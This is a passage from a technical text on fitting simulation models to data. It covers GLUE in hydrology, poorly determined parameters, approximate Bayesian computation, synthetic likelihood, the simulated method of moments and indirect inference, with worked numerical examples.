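Hydrologists met the same difficulty when they fitted models of how rain becomes river flow. Beven calls it equifinality when many parameter sets, or even different model structures, fit the observations acceptably. Equifinality is broader than non-identifiability because it includes rival explanations of how a catchment works. A modeller can always avoid it by reporting the best fit, but Beven notes that the best set tends to change with the period of data used.

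In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley proposed generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), which keeps all the acceptable fits. The modeller draws many parameter sets from wide ranges, runs the simulator with each, and scores the output against the record. The modeller then rejects the sets that score below a threshold and weights the predictions from the remaining sets by score. The quantiles of the weighted predictions form the forecast interval. The score can be a formal likelihood, but hydrologists have often used informal measures such as the share of the variance in river flow that the model reproduces.

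The threshold is difficult to justify. Beven mentions a 1985 study that accepted the top 30% of runs. He proposes instead setting limits of acceptability in advance, based on errors in the measurements and the inputs. A model has to stay within the limits at every observation, so every model can fail. In one application, all parameter sets of a catchment model failed 10 of 13 limits. In a 1968 study, Frank Press tested five million random models of the Earth's interior against measurements such as the travel times of seismic waves. Six passed, and Press then eliminated three as implausible.

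Statisticians objected to the informal scores. Mantovan and Todini (2006) argued that GLUE is incoherent, meaning that it does not use data as the rules of probability require. Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, concluded that GLUE fails to achieve its purpose when used with an informal likelihood. The conference version of their paper uses a simple linear rainfall model for which correct intervals are available, and GLUE's intervals generally disagree with them.

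Suppose one parameter set leaves 20% of the variance in river flow unexplained and another leaves 21%. An informal score that weights each set by the fraction of variance it explains gives them weights of 0.80 and 0.79, whether the record has 100 observations or 1,000. If the errors are independent and normal, the likelihood at the best-fitting error variance is proportional to that variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of observations. The second set's likelihood is therefore about 11 times lower than the first's after 100 observations, and about 40 billion times lower after 1,000.

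Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers prepared to make very strong assumptions about the errors. The critics had tested GLUE on artificial cases where those assumptions held. In a real catchment, the model's errors are correlated and partly due to its structure, so a factor of 40 billion is absurdly overconfident.

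Treating a thousand correlated errors as independent exaggerates the evidence, but an informal score that ignores the length of the record doesn't measure the evidence at all. A GLUE interval based on such a score has no particular coverage, so a forecaster shouldn't present it as a 90% interval. The set of acceptable models is still useful for finding out how far forecasts can differ among models that the historical data don't rule out.

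### When loose parameters matter

James Sethna, a physicist and co-author of the 2007 study of biological models, and his colleagues argue that modellers should focus more on predictions and less on parameters. Their main example is a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the fitted model gave tight predictions of how the cells would react to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

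Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely one would have to measure the parameters directly to predict as well as the fit had. One prediction, of a protein's activity after part of the signalling network had been blocked, depended on 24 parameters, and all 24 would have to be known to within 25%. If one reaction rate was known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction became useless, even if the other 23 parameters were known precisely. The same was true for about 18 of the 24 parameters. The fit had done better because it constrained the combinations of parameters that controlled the cells' behaviour, even though it left each parameter uncertain.

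Whether this works for a given forecast depends on which combinations the forecast uses. If g lists the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the parameters, and v_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, the variance of the forecast due to the parameters is approximately

Σ (g · v_i)² / λ_i.

A loose combination has a tiny λ_i, but it does no harm if g · v_i is small enough.

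In the two-rate example, suppose the measurement errors are 0.001. The forecast of the total at t = 1.5 is 0.388 with a standard error of 0.0008, which is smaller than the error of a single measurement. If someone then shuts down the second process, so that only exp(−k₁t) remains, the forecast for t = 1.5 is 0.223 with a standard error of 0.0057, about seven times the previous one. The error is larger because the new forecast depends on the first process alone, and the old data are measurements of only the sum of the two.

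This problem especially affects long-run forecasts. For example, suppose an economy starts with an output of 1, grows at a rate r while it is small, and slows down as output approaches a ceiling K. Output reaches about 4.5 after 50 years with either r = 3% and K = 1,000 or r = 3.06% and K = 100. The two paths never differ by more than 0.6% in those 50 years, which is well within the measurement error of most historical records. After 200 years, output is 288 in the first economy and 82 in the second. A forecast for the next year or two could safely ignore K, but a rough independent estimate of K would improve the 200-year forecast more than decades of extra data from the early period.

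The simulated economy in Mark-0 has distinct phases, including full employment and persistent unemployment, and small parameter changes can tip it from one to another. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found that the stiffest parameter combination usually pointed towards the nearest such transition, so it changes with the economy's position. A forecast can therefore also fail when the economy changes phase, because a combination that made no difference in the first phase, and so could not be estimated from its data, may be decisive in the next.

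Sethna and colleagues recognise that loose parameters can affect predictions. They regard a prediction from a single best-fitting parameter set as nearly worthless and rely on the spread of predictions across all the sets that fit. They also acknowledge that a model can fit well and still be wrong, for instance because one pathway in it represents two real ones. The spread across parameter sets does not include that error. Their biological evidence is strongest for interventions on a network whose parts are mostly known, an easier case than forecasting an economy with new technology. As later sections explain, models of AI-driven growth have ridges of parameter values that fit history equally well but lead to different futures.

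### What to do about undetermined parameters

If the data determine only a combination of parameters, the modeller can make that combination the parameter. Writing the adoption model with c in terms of c × a and c × b removes the redundancy without changing any forecast of adoptions under the same conditions. But to forecast the effect of an advertising campaign that would raise c alone, the modeller needs to know how far c is from its maximum of 1, which the data do not determine.

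Economists often fix a parameter at a value taken from elsewhere. Smets and Wouters fixed five, including both curvatures. The remaining estimates then look precise, but they are conditional on the fixed values. For example, the estimate of how often firms reset prices depends on the assumed curvature. The modeller should refit with other plausible values and report how much the forecast changes. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* takes a gentler approach, adding penalty terms for the undetermined combinations so that the fit has a unique solution. A penalty acts like a prior, so the estimates of those combinations still come from the penalty rather than the data.

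The best remedy is usually to add a different kind of data. In the two-rate example with errors of 1, a second measurement of the total at t = 1 raises the small eigenvalue by only 0.2%, whereas one measurement of the first process alone at that time, with the same error, raises it 34-fold. For a growth simulator, data on research spending or equipment prices may help more than another century of data on total output, provided the simulator also produces those quantities. The modeller can check this before collecting any data by adding the proposed series to the simulated data and recalculating the Fisher matrix.

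When no such data exist, the remaining option is to report the whole set of parameter values that fit and run the forecast from all of them. Random draws may miss the far ends of a long, thin set, so it helps to move along the loose combinations until the fit becomes unacceptable. In the growth example, the fit stays acceptable however high K goes. The only upper limit the data then place on the 200-year forecast is unchecked exponential growth at about 3%, which would multiply output by roughly 400.

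## Approximate Bayesian computation and synthetic likelihood

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is the simplest way to find a set of parameter values that fit the data, rather than a single best one. It works with any program that a modeller can run many times, and *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) describes it as arguably the most popular method of simulation-based inference.

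### The rejection algorithm

The basic version has four steps:

1. Draw parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with them and calculate the summary statistics s of its output.
3. Keep θ if the distance between s and the observed summaries s_obs is at most h, the tolerance. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough kept draws, usually at least several hundred.

The kept draws are a sample from the distribution

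p_h(θ | s_obs) ∝ p(θ) × P(‖s − s_obs‖ ≤ h | θ).

This is Bayes' rule with the likelihood replaced by the probability that the simulated summaries fall within h of the observed ones. The method doesn't need to calculate that probability, because parameter values whose simulations fall that close twice as often are accepted twice as often. As h shrinks to zero, the distribution of accepted values approaches p(θ | s_obs), which is the full posterior only if the summaries are sufficient.

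Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, use the algorithm to estimate the rate at which tiny particles occur in a block of steel, given a slice that shows 112 of them. With h = 0, a draw was accepted only if its simulation produced exactly 112 particles. About 0.5% of draws did so, and they reproduced the exact posterior, as in the tuberculosis example. Allowing a difference of 10 particles raised the acceptance rate to 10.5%, and allowing 20 raised it to 20.5%, but the posterior became visibly too wide. With h = 10, the result is an average of the exact posteriors for every count from 102 to 122, weighted by how often the prior and the simulator produce each count.

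### How the tolerance widens the posterior

A simple case shows how much too wide. Suppose there is one summary, normally distributed around the parameter with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. Among the kept draws, the simulated summary is uniform between s_obs − h and s_obs + h, which has a variance of h²/3. The parameter varies around each simulated summary with a variance of 1. The two variations are independent, so the posterior variance is

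1 + h²/3.

With h = 1, the standard deviation is 15% too large, and with h = 3, a tolerance of three standard errors, it is twice the correct value. If the parameter is a growth rate that the data determine with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the correct 95% interval for output a century ahead extends a factor of 1.8 above and below the central forecast. With h = 3, the factor would be about 3.2.

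*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) shows that the widened posterior is exactly right if the summaries are sufficient and the real data equal the simulator's output plus a uniform error of up to the tolerance h. The tolerance can therefore represent an error that the simulator omits, provided the tolerance is a realistic size for that error. This argument is less useful when the observation model already includes measurement error, because the tolerance then adds a second error.

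### The cost of many summaries

Reducing the tolerance h lowers the acceptance rate, which falls roughly as hᵈ with d summaries. Halving h therefore takes twice as many runs with one summary, 32 times as many with five, and about a thousand times as many with ten.

Barber, Voss and Webster (2013), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, work out the best compromise between a small tolerance and a large number of kept draws. The bias is proportional to h², and with the best choice of h the total error shrinks in proportion to

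(number of runs)^(−2/(d + 4)).

Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as many runs with one summary statistic, 23 times as many with five and 128 times as many with ten. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling from a known posterior would take four times as many draws.

Comparing raw data usually works worse than comparing summaries. Sisson and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a distribution with four parameters, ran the simulator 100,000 times and kept the closest 0.5% of draws. The true parameters were far from the kept draws when they compared all 1,000 values, but in the middle of them when they compared four well-chosen summaries.

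Extra summaries can also distort the posterior. Another of their examples fits a Poisson model to the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. A Poisson distribution has equal mean and variance, but these counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. The mean is sufficient, so adding the standard deviation as a second summary changes nothing if the match is exact. With a tolerance of 0.3, however, the posterior moves towards higher rates, because accepted runs can now match the mean less closely if they match the standard deviation better. Adding summaries until the posterior stops changing is therefore unsafe, especially if the model doesn't fit.

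### Choosing the distance and the tolerance

The distance needs a common scale. If a modeller records average growth as a fraction, it might vary by 0.003 between runs, while the autocorrelation of growth varies by 0.14. An unscaled distance would then practically ignore growth. Dividing each summary by its standard deviation across runs solves this. The Mahalanobis distance,

√[(s − s_obs)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_obs)],

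where Σ is the covariance matrix of the summaries, also allows for correlations between them. It matters which runs supply Σ. Draws from a wide prior may include a few explosive economies that inflate the spread of one summary and so almost remove it from the distance. Runs near a rough first estimate of the parameters are a better guide.

Few people fix h in advance. *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) describes the usual alternative, which is to do a set number of runs and keep a fixed share with the smallest distances. *Variable opportunities for outcrossing result in hotspots of novel genetic variation* uses this method to study a disease spreading between patches of plants. The numbers of plants and pathogen strains varied from patch to patch, so a likelihood was difficult to write down. The researchers drew parameters from the prior, simulated 100,000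 data sets, transformed the summaries to make them closer to normal, and kept the 500 closest data sets. They concluded that new strains arise mainly in hotspots, because the opportunities for different strains to mate vary from place to place.

Keeping 500 draws is enough for a posterior mean, but only about 12 of them lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the ends are imprecise. Keeping a fixed share of draws also means that some are accepted even if none fits the data. The modeller should check the largest distance kept, in standard deviations of each summary, and repeat the analysis with half as many draws kept. If the posterior narrows noticeably, the tolerance was still too large.

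### Regression adjustment

In 2002, Beaumont, Zhang and Balding, in *Approximate Bayesian computation in population genetics*, found a way to remove much of the widening without any more runs. They fitted a linear regression of the kept parameter values on their simulated summaries, then used its slope b to move each draw to where it would probably have been if its summaries had matched the data exactly:

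θ_adjusted = θ − b × (s − s_obs).

Suppose a kept draw has a growth parameter of 2.6%, its simulated history grew by 2.5% a year, and the real economy grew by 2.0%. If the regression slope is 0.8, the adjusted value is 2.6 − 0.8 × (2.5 − 2.0) = 2.2%. The regression usually gives more weight to runs whose output was closer to the data.

In the normal example above, the slope is 1, so subtracting s − s_obs removes the entire h²/3 term and leaves a posterior variance of 1 for any tolerance. Real simulators are less simple, but the relationship between the parameter and the summaries only has to be roughly linear among the kept draws, not across the whole prior. *Regression approaches for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2017) also covers a version for when the spread of the parameter changes with the summaries.

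The regression's straight line can still fit badly. In the thrown-ball example, the low and high throws cancel out, so the adjustment does nothing. Adjusted values can also fall outside the prior's range, such as a negative variance, which modellers usually prevent by adjusting the logarithm of the parameter. More seriously, *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* warns that the adjustment can behave erratically if the simulator is wrong. The observed summaries may then lie far from any used to fit the regression. Neural posterior estimation takes the same idea further, and *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) calls regression adjustment its predecessor.

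### Markov chain and sequential versions

Rejection wastes most of its runs if the prior is much wider than the posterior. Marjoram and colleagues addressed this in 2003 with a Markov chain version. The program proposes a small random step from the current parameter values and runs the simulator there. The chain stays where it is if the result is outside the tolerance, and otherwise moves with a probability that depends on the prior (and on the proposal rule, if steps in one direction are more likely than steps back). The chain therefore mostly visits parameter values that fit the data, but with a small tolerance it can stay at one point for thousands of runs. *On the use of approximate Bayesian computation Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) recommends running the chain with a large tolerance and then correcting the output to any smaller tolerance, with confidence intervals for the corrected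 estimates.

Sequential versions use a whole population of draws and reduce the tolerance in rounds. The first round is ordinary rejection with a large h. In each later round, the program picks a surviving draw at random, moves it slightly, runs the simulator and applies the new, smaller tolerance. Survivors then need weights,

w(θ) ∝ p(θ) / Σⱼ wⱼ K(θ | θⱼ),

where θⱼ and wⱼ are the draws and weights from the previous round and K is the distribution of the random moves. The denominator corrects for the fact that these proposals no longer come from the prior.

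An early sequential algorithm from 2007 lacked this correction. *A note on the ABC-PRC algorithm of Sissons et al. (2007)* (2008) tested it on a problem with a known posterior variance of 0.9. With random moves of variance 0.1, the algorithm converged smoothly to about 0.26. Each round in effect used the previous posterior as its prior and so counted the same data again. A short calculation on that assumption gives 0.25. With moves of variance 10, the result was 0.84. Smooth convergence therefore does not show that a sampler is correct, and testing it on a problem with a known answer is worth the small effort.

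The tolerances can be set automatically. *Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation* (2008) mentions taking each one from a quantile of the distances in earlier rounds, such as the median. The program can also recalculate the scale of each summary in every round, since the early rounds contain many implausible runs. A practical rule is to stop when reducing the tolerance further no longer changes the forecast, or when the acceptance rate is so low that continuing would take too much computation.

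The simulator's randomness limits the acceptance rate, however good the proposals are. In the steel example, even the best-fitting rate produces exactly 112 particles in only about 4% of runs, so the acceptance rate for exact matches can't exceed that. With several summaries, the limit is much lower.

### Synthetic likelihood

Synthetic likelihood does not use a tolerance. Wood developed it in *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems* (2010) for animal populations whose fluctuations are chaotic or nearly chaotic. In these populations, a tiny change in the random shocks or the parameters soon produces a completely different trajectory, so comparing simulated and real numbers date by date is useless. Wood instead used summaries that do not depend on when individual peaks occur, and applied the method to A. J. Nicholson's blowfly experiments.

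At a given θ, the modeller runs the simulator n times and calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the summaries. If the summaries are roughly normal, the log-likelihood of the observed ones is, apart from a constant,

log L(θ) = −½ log |Σ| − ½ (s_obs − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s_obs − μ).

Markov chain Monte Carlo then uses the synthetic likelihood in place of the real one, with n new simulator runs at every proposed θ. In the normal example, the method gives a posterior variance close to the correct value of 1.

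The number of runs n has to exceed the number of summaries, or Σ has no inverse. If n is too small, the estimated likelihood is noisy and the chain gets stuck at points where the estimate happened to be too high. Frazier, Nott and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference using synthetic likelihood*, repeat the advice to choose n so that the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is between 1 and 3. They also report that n has to grow with the square of the number of summaries, or only in proportion to it if the modeller ignores the correlations between them. Ignoring real correlations gives intervals of the wrong width, for which they derive a correction. Synthetic likelihood still handles many summaries much better than plain ABC, and its efficiency is similar to that of ABC with regression adjustment. But a chain of 20,000 steps with 200 runs per step needs 4 million runs, which would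 take 46 days on one processor if each run took a second.

The normal approximation is most reliable for averages over many weakly related observations. It is doubtful for maxima, counts of rare events, and the final level of a growing series. The worst case for a growth forecaster is a simulator with two regimes. Suppose that at some θ, half the runs average 5% growth and the other half average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points within each group. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Under this distribution, an observed 3%, which the simulator practically never produces, is 1.6 times as likely as 1%, which is typical of half the runs.

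Plotting the simulated summaries at a few plausible parameter values would expose this problem. *Robust Bayesian Synthetic Likelihood via a Semi-Parametric Approach* (An, Nott and Drovandi, 2018) estimates the shape of each summary's distribution from the runs and assumes normality only for the dependence between summaries. This method was often much more accurate than standard synthetic likelihood and didn't need noticeably more runs, although the standard method was sometimes remarkably robust. Strongly curved relationships between summaries remain a problem for both.

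### Choosing between models

ABC seems to offer an easy way to compare rival simulators. The modeller draws a model at random, draws its parameters, runs it, and keeps the draw if the simulated summaries are close enough to the observed ones. The share of kept draws from each model estimates its posterior probability.

*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) showed that this estimate can be badly wrong even when the same summaries work well for estimating parameters. In one example, a set of counts comes from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. The sum of the counts is sufficient for the parameter of each model, but it doesn't identify the right model. If the counts average 1, the Poisson has a variance of 1 and the geometric a variance of 2, so a few hundred counts would normally be enough to tell them apart. But the evidence from the sum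 alone converges to odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the Poisson as the number of counts grows, whichever model produced them. As *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (2011) points out, more computing power can reduce the error from the tolerance but can't restore information that the summaries have discarded.

Robert and colleagues also tested realistic models of population history, for which they could approximate the likelihood by other means. They simulated 2 million data sets and kept the 500 closest to each of 100 test cases. With 24 summary statistics, ABC and the likelihood approximation almost always selected the same history. With 15, they selected different histories in 12% of cases, and in a more complex experiment they did so in 26%. These data sets were deliberately uninformative. With far more genetic data, ABC selected the correct history every time.

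They advise treating ABC model probabilities as exploratory and measuring how often the procedure picks the wrong model. For a growth forecaster, this means simulating perhaps 500 records from a steady-growth model and 500 from an accelerating one, running the whole procedure on each record, and counting the errors. If average growth is the only summary, the error rate will be close to 50% whenever both models can produce the same averages. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) describes a two-stage remedy that estimates the model probabilities from the simulations, then uses those estimates as the summaries for a second round of ABC.

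### When to use ABC in 2026

ABC is a sensible choice when the simulator is fast and has only a few parameters that a few summaries can capture. At one second per run, 100,000 runs take 28 hours on one processor, or under two hours on 16. Analysts can reuse the stored runs with different summaries, tolerances and adjustments, and for simulated test records, whereas a Markov chain has to start again. They can also inspect the accepted histories to see how they differ from the real one, and use ABC to independently check a neural network's posterior in a simplified version of the problem. ABC is a poor choice when each run takes hours or the fit depends on dozens of summaries. Platt considers its appeal for economic agent-based models limited because nearly all versions depend on summaries. Dyer and colleagues needed far fewer runs with neural methods.

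Rejection and regression adjustment take only a few dozen lines of code. The Python package pyABC runs sequential ABC, and the R package abc performs rejection, regression adjustment and model choice on stored runs. For synthetic likelihood, the R package synlik can plot slices of the likelihood, run the Markov chain and check whether the summaries are close to normal. Fasiolo and Wood document synlik in *Synthetic Likelihood Methods for Intractable Likelihoods*.

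## Simulated moments and indirect inference in economics

Economists were fitting simulators to summary statistics almost a decade before population geneticists developed ABC. They were trying to estimate models of individual choice, such as how commuters with randomly varying tastes choose among several ways to travel. The probability that a commuter takes the bus is an integral over all the tastes that put the bus first, and the integral has one dimension fewer than the number of options. McFadden (1987), in *A Method of Simulated Moments for Estimation of Discrete Response Models*, considered direct numerical integration practical for up to four options. Earlier researchers had tried to simulate each probability and put it into the likelihood, but estimating small probabilities took an impractical number of draws.

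McFadden avoided calculating each person's likelihood by comparing averages over many people. If every simulated commuter has separate random numbers, the simulation errors largely cancel, so even one draw per person is enough. Ariel Pakes and David Pollard independently reached similar results, and both papers appeared in *Econometrica* in 1989. Four years later, Darrell Duffie and Kenneth Singleton published a version for time series of asset prices, where the data are one history instead of a sample of people.

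### The simulated method of moments

Economists call the summary statistics "moments", although they use the word for much more than means and variances. The simulated method of moments (SMM) chooses the parameters θ that minimise

Q(θ) = [s_obs − s̄(θ)]ᵀ W [s_obs − s̄(θ)],

where s_obs contains the observed summaries and s̄(θ) is the average of the simulated ones over S samples, each as long as the real record. The weighting matrix W determines how much each mismatch counts. The standard choice is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the summaries, which makes Q the square of the Mahalanobis distance used in ABC. The difference is that ABC compares each run with the data separately, whereas SMM averages the runs first.

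If the simulator is correct and the record is long, the covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately

(1 + 1/S) × (Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J)⁻¹.

J measures how the average summaries change with each parameter, as in the approximation to the Fisher matrix. The factor 1 + 1/S arises because the observed summaries have covariance Σ and the average of S simulated ones adds Σ/S. With one simulated sample, the variance is twice what it would be with unlimited simulation, which McFadden expresses as 50% efficiency. Nine samples give 90% efficiency. Further simulation brings little benefit, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the observed record.

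The modeller has to use the same random numbers at every trial value of θ. Suppose a simulator produces 50 years of growth with random shocks of 2 percentage points a year. With fixed shocks, raising the growth parameter by 0.1 points raises simulated average growth by exactly 0.1. With new shocks each time, two runs at the same setting typically differ by about 0.4 points, so a search program would mostly respond to noise. Fixed draws aren't enough when the simulator includes choices between distinct options, because these turn Q into a series of flat steps. Differentiable simulators have the same problem, and *Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models* (Bruins, Duffy and colleagues, 2015) solves it in the same way, by smoothing the choices.

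If there are more summaries than parameters, usually no parameter setting will match them all, and the remaining mismatch can be used to test the simulator. With q summaries, k parameters and W = Σ⁻¹, the minimum of Q divided by (1 + 1/S) should follow a chi-squared distribution with q − k degrees of freedom if the simulator is correct. Economists call this the test of overidentifying restrictions. For nine summaries and seven parameters, a value above 5.99 would reject the simulator at the 5% level. Passing the test is weak evidence for the simulator when the record is short, because even a large mismatch is then within sampling error.

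The theory behind the standard errors and the test assumes that the summaries converge as the record grows, but a summary such as average output never converges in a growing economy. For a short or trending record, the modeller should therefore use S separate histories rather than one very long run, and can check the standard errors by simulating a few hundred records at the estimated parameters and refitting the model to each.

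### Indirect inference

Indirect inference replaces the list of summaries with an auxiliary model, a simple statistical model that is easy to fit but may be wrong. The modeller fits it to the real data, fits it again to simulated data, and adjusts θ until the two sets of auxiliary estimates agree. Anthony Smith proposed this in 1993 using vector autoregressions, which regress each series on recent values of all the series. Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault generalised the idea in *Indirect Inference* (1993) to estimation from what they call an "incorrect" criterion.

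The binding function b(θ) is the value that the auxiliary estimates approach as the simulated sample grows. *ABC and Indirect Inference* (2018) explains that it must be one-to-one so that the auxiliary estimates correspond to a single θ. The auxiliary model's errors reduce precision, but they do not bias the result if the simulator is correct, because they affect the real and simulated estimates in the same way. According to *Indirect Inference With(Out) Constraints* (2016), the loss of precision compared with maximum likelihood depends on how far the auxiliary model is from containing the simulator as a special case.

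A moving-average process shows how the inversion works. Each value is a new random shock plus a fraction θ of the previous one:

x_t = u_t + θu_{t−1}.

The auxiliary model is a first-order autoregression, which predicts each value as a multiple of the one before. If the shocks have a variance of 1, x has a variance of 1 + θ² and a covariance of θ between neighbouring values. The fitted multiple therefore tends to

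b(θ) = θ / (1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.5, this is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A modeller who knew only the 0.4 could simulate long series at different values of θ and find that 0.3 gives 0.28, 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.7 gives 0.47. But θ = 2 also gives 2/5 = 0.4. If the size of the shocks is unknown, a better auxiliary model would not help to separate the two values, because a process with θ = 2 and normal shocks half as large has exactly the same distribution as the original. Economists normally require θ to lie between −1 and 1, which leaves 0.5 as the only solution.

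The restriction makes the estimate unique, but not always precise. At θ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the fitted multiple changes the estimate by only about 0.02. At θ = 0.9, the binding function b(θ) is almost flat, so a multiple that is 0.01 too low gives an estimate of 0.80. A multiple that is 0.01 too high matches no θ, since b(θ) never exceeds 0.5.

An autoregression with more lags retains more information. Ghysels, Khalaf and Vodounou (1994), in *Simulation Based Inference in Moving Average Models*, used eight lags and simulated 1,000 series of 200 observations with a true coefficient of 0.99. Indirect inference had a typical (root mean squared) error of 0.084, compared with 0.130 for a method that takes the coefficient directly from the autoregression. With a true coefficient of 0.5, the direct method had the smaller error, 0.073 compared with 0.087. They also tested Ronald Gallant and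 George Tauchen's variant, which fits the auxiliary model only to the real data and then searches for a θ whose simulated data would leave that fit unchanged. This avoids refitting the auxiliary model at every trial value, but its error was 0.149 at a true coefficient of 0.99.

### A general-equilibrium example

Smith used indirect inference to estimate a real business cycle model from US data. In this kind of general-equilibrium model, households decide how much to save, and random changes in productivity drive output. A textbook version is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose capital lasts one period and households save a constant share αβ of output, where α is the exponent on capital in production and β is the weight that households place on the next period. If the logarithm of productivity has an autocorrelation of ρ, log output follows

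y_t = constant + (α + ρ)y_{t−1} − αρy_{t−2} + shock.

With α = 0.33 and ρ = 0.9, the coefficients of a two-lag autoregression of output tend to 1.23 and −0.297. Swapping the two values gives the same coefficients, so output data alone cannot distinguish booms that last because productivity stays high from booms that last because they leave more capital behind. An identification test based on small parameter changes, such as Iskrev's, would miss this problem because the two solutions are far apart. Data on saving would solve it, since with β = 0.95 households save 31% of output in the first case and 86% in the second.

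### Simulated stock markets

Platt describes SMM as the most widely used distance-minimising method for fitting economic agent-based models. For example, Franke and Westerhoff fitted seven versions of a simulated stock market to the S&P 500 index in *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics* (2011; published in a journal in 2012). In all seven, "fundamentalists" expect the price to return to its underlying value, "chartists" follow recent trends, and traders switch between the groups. The chartists' demand is more erratic, so the market becomes volatile when there are many of them. The versions differ mainly in why traders switch, for example because one strategy has been more profitable or because they follow the crowd.

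The record contained 6,866 daily observations from January 1980 to March 2007. Franke and Westerhoff chose nine moments to represent well-known features of stock markets:

- the correlation between one day's return and the next, which is close to zero;
- an index of how common extreme returns are;
- the average size of daily price changes;
- six autocorrelations of the size of price changes, at lags from 1 to 100 days, because volatile days come in clusters that fade slowly.

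They estimated the covariance matrix of these moments by cutting the real record into blocks of 250 or 750 days and reassembling them at random 5,000 times. At each trial setting, they simulated a series ten times as long as the real one, always with the same random numbers.

To judge the fits, Franke and Westerhoff ran each fitted version 5,000 times over 6,750 days, about the length of the real record. A run passed if its distance Q from the real moments was below the 95th percentile of Q for the reassembled records. The winning version, in which traders follow the crowd but become wary of chartism when prices are far from their underlying value, passed in 32.6% of runs. The other six passed in 12.7% to 24.1%. Franke and Westerhoff consider 32.6% respectable, although a perfect model should pass roughly 95% of the time.

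Franke and Westerhoff also counted how often all nine moments fell inside the 95% confidence intervals around their real values. The winner scored only 10.1%, against 22.1% for a version with the same motives but more gradual switching. They then refitted the best versions with a distance that heavily penalised any moment near or beyond the edge of its interval, and the original winner regained first place with 26.6%. Only 32.6% of the reassembled real records passed this second test (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), so 26.6% is much better than it looks. However, the refit reduced the winner's score on the first test from 32.6% to 19.5%. They also tuned the penalties by trial and error on the same record that they used for the scoring, so 26.6% probably overstates how well the model would do on new data.

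### The argument over moments

The stock market study shows how choosing moments by hand can protect a fit from a known flaw in the simulator. Large falls in stock prices are more common than large rises, but Franke and Westerhoff left this asymmetry out of their moments because their models had no mechanism to produce it. A fit that used every feature of the data might have distorted other parameters to compensate. *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing and its* (2016) extends their model and defends selective matching more generally, arguing that an agent-based model should explain a market's most important facts and isn't supposed to reproduce the market exactly.

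This protects the parameter estimates but not necessarily the forecast. A simulator without the asymmetry will still underestimate the risk of a crash, however well it matches the other moments. Leaving out a feature is therefore much easier to justify when the forecast doesn't depend on it.

The choice of statistics can also leave parameters undetermined without the modeller noticing. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, simulated workers who choose between two sectors in each of two periods. They first used the averages of log wages, squared log wages and sector choices, which contained almost no information about how strongly a worker's wage shocks were correlated over time. Plotting the fit against each parameter revealed the problem, and adding the product of the two periods' log wages solved it. They acknowledge that such plots can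 still miss an undetermined combination of parameters.

Matching every available summary is not a good alternative. In another of their experiments, they estimated the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from 200 observations by matching the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. With eleven powers, the standard error was eight times that of maximum likelihood, even with the theoretically best weights, partly because those weights have to be estimated too. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019) warns that the standard weighting matrix can require inverting a nearly singular matrix. If two summaries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, a simulator that misses both by 1 in the same direction has a distance of about 1 with this weighting, while a simulator that misses only one of them by 1 has a distance of about 50. A small error in the estimated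 correlation can therefore change which parameters look best.

*A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* (2021) points out that an efficient auxiliary model often takes a lot of work to devise, and proposes matching randomly chosen functions of the data instead. It argues that 2k + 1 such functions will typically be enough to identify k parameters. Choosing them at random removes the modeller's discretion, but it also means the modeller can't leave out features that the simulator is known to get wrong.

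### Informal calibration and Bayesian fitting

Macroeconomists have often calibrated models informally, taking some parameters from studies of households or from long-run averages and adjusting the rest until the simulated variances and correlations look right. Franke and Westerhoff describe a similar practice among modellers of financial markets until a few years before their study. SMM can use the same targets, but it requires the modeller to state them and their weights, and it provides standard errors and a test. This advantage disappears if the modeller tries several sets of moments and reports only the best result.

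SMM needs no prior and often far fewer runs than Bayesian fitting. A search over 500 settings with ten samples each takes 5,000 runs, whereas the ABC example above used 100,000. However, SMM returns a single best setting, with standard errors that assume a symmetrical spread around it. In the earlier growth example, any high ceiling K fitted the first 50 years about equally well, so the 200-year forecast would depend on the value of K at which the SMM search stopped. A Bayesian fit would include the whole range, although the prior would determine the weights within it. Averaging over runs can also mislead if the simulator has two regimes, as in the synthetic likelihood example. SMM would count an observed growth rate halfway between them as a perfect match to the simulated average, although almost no run produces that rate.

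### Adversarial estimation

Kaji and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2023, let a classifier find the features to match. The classifier, or discriminator, receives real and simulated observations and learns to tell them apart. The modeller then looks for the parameters at which even the best discriminator does badly:

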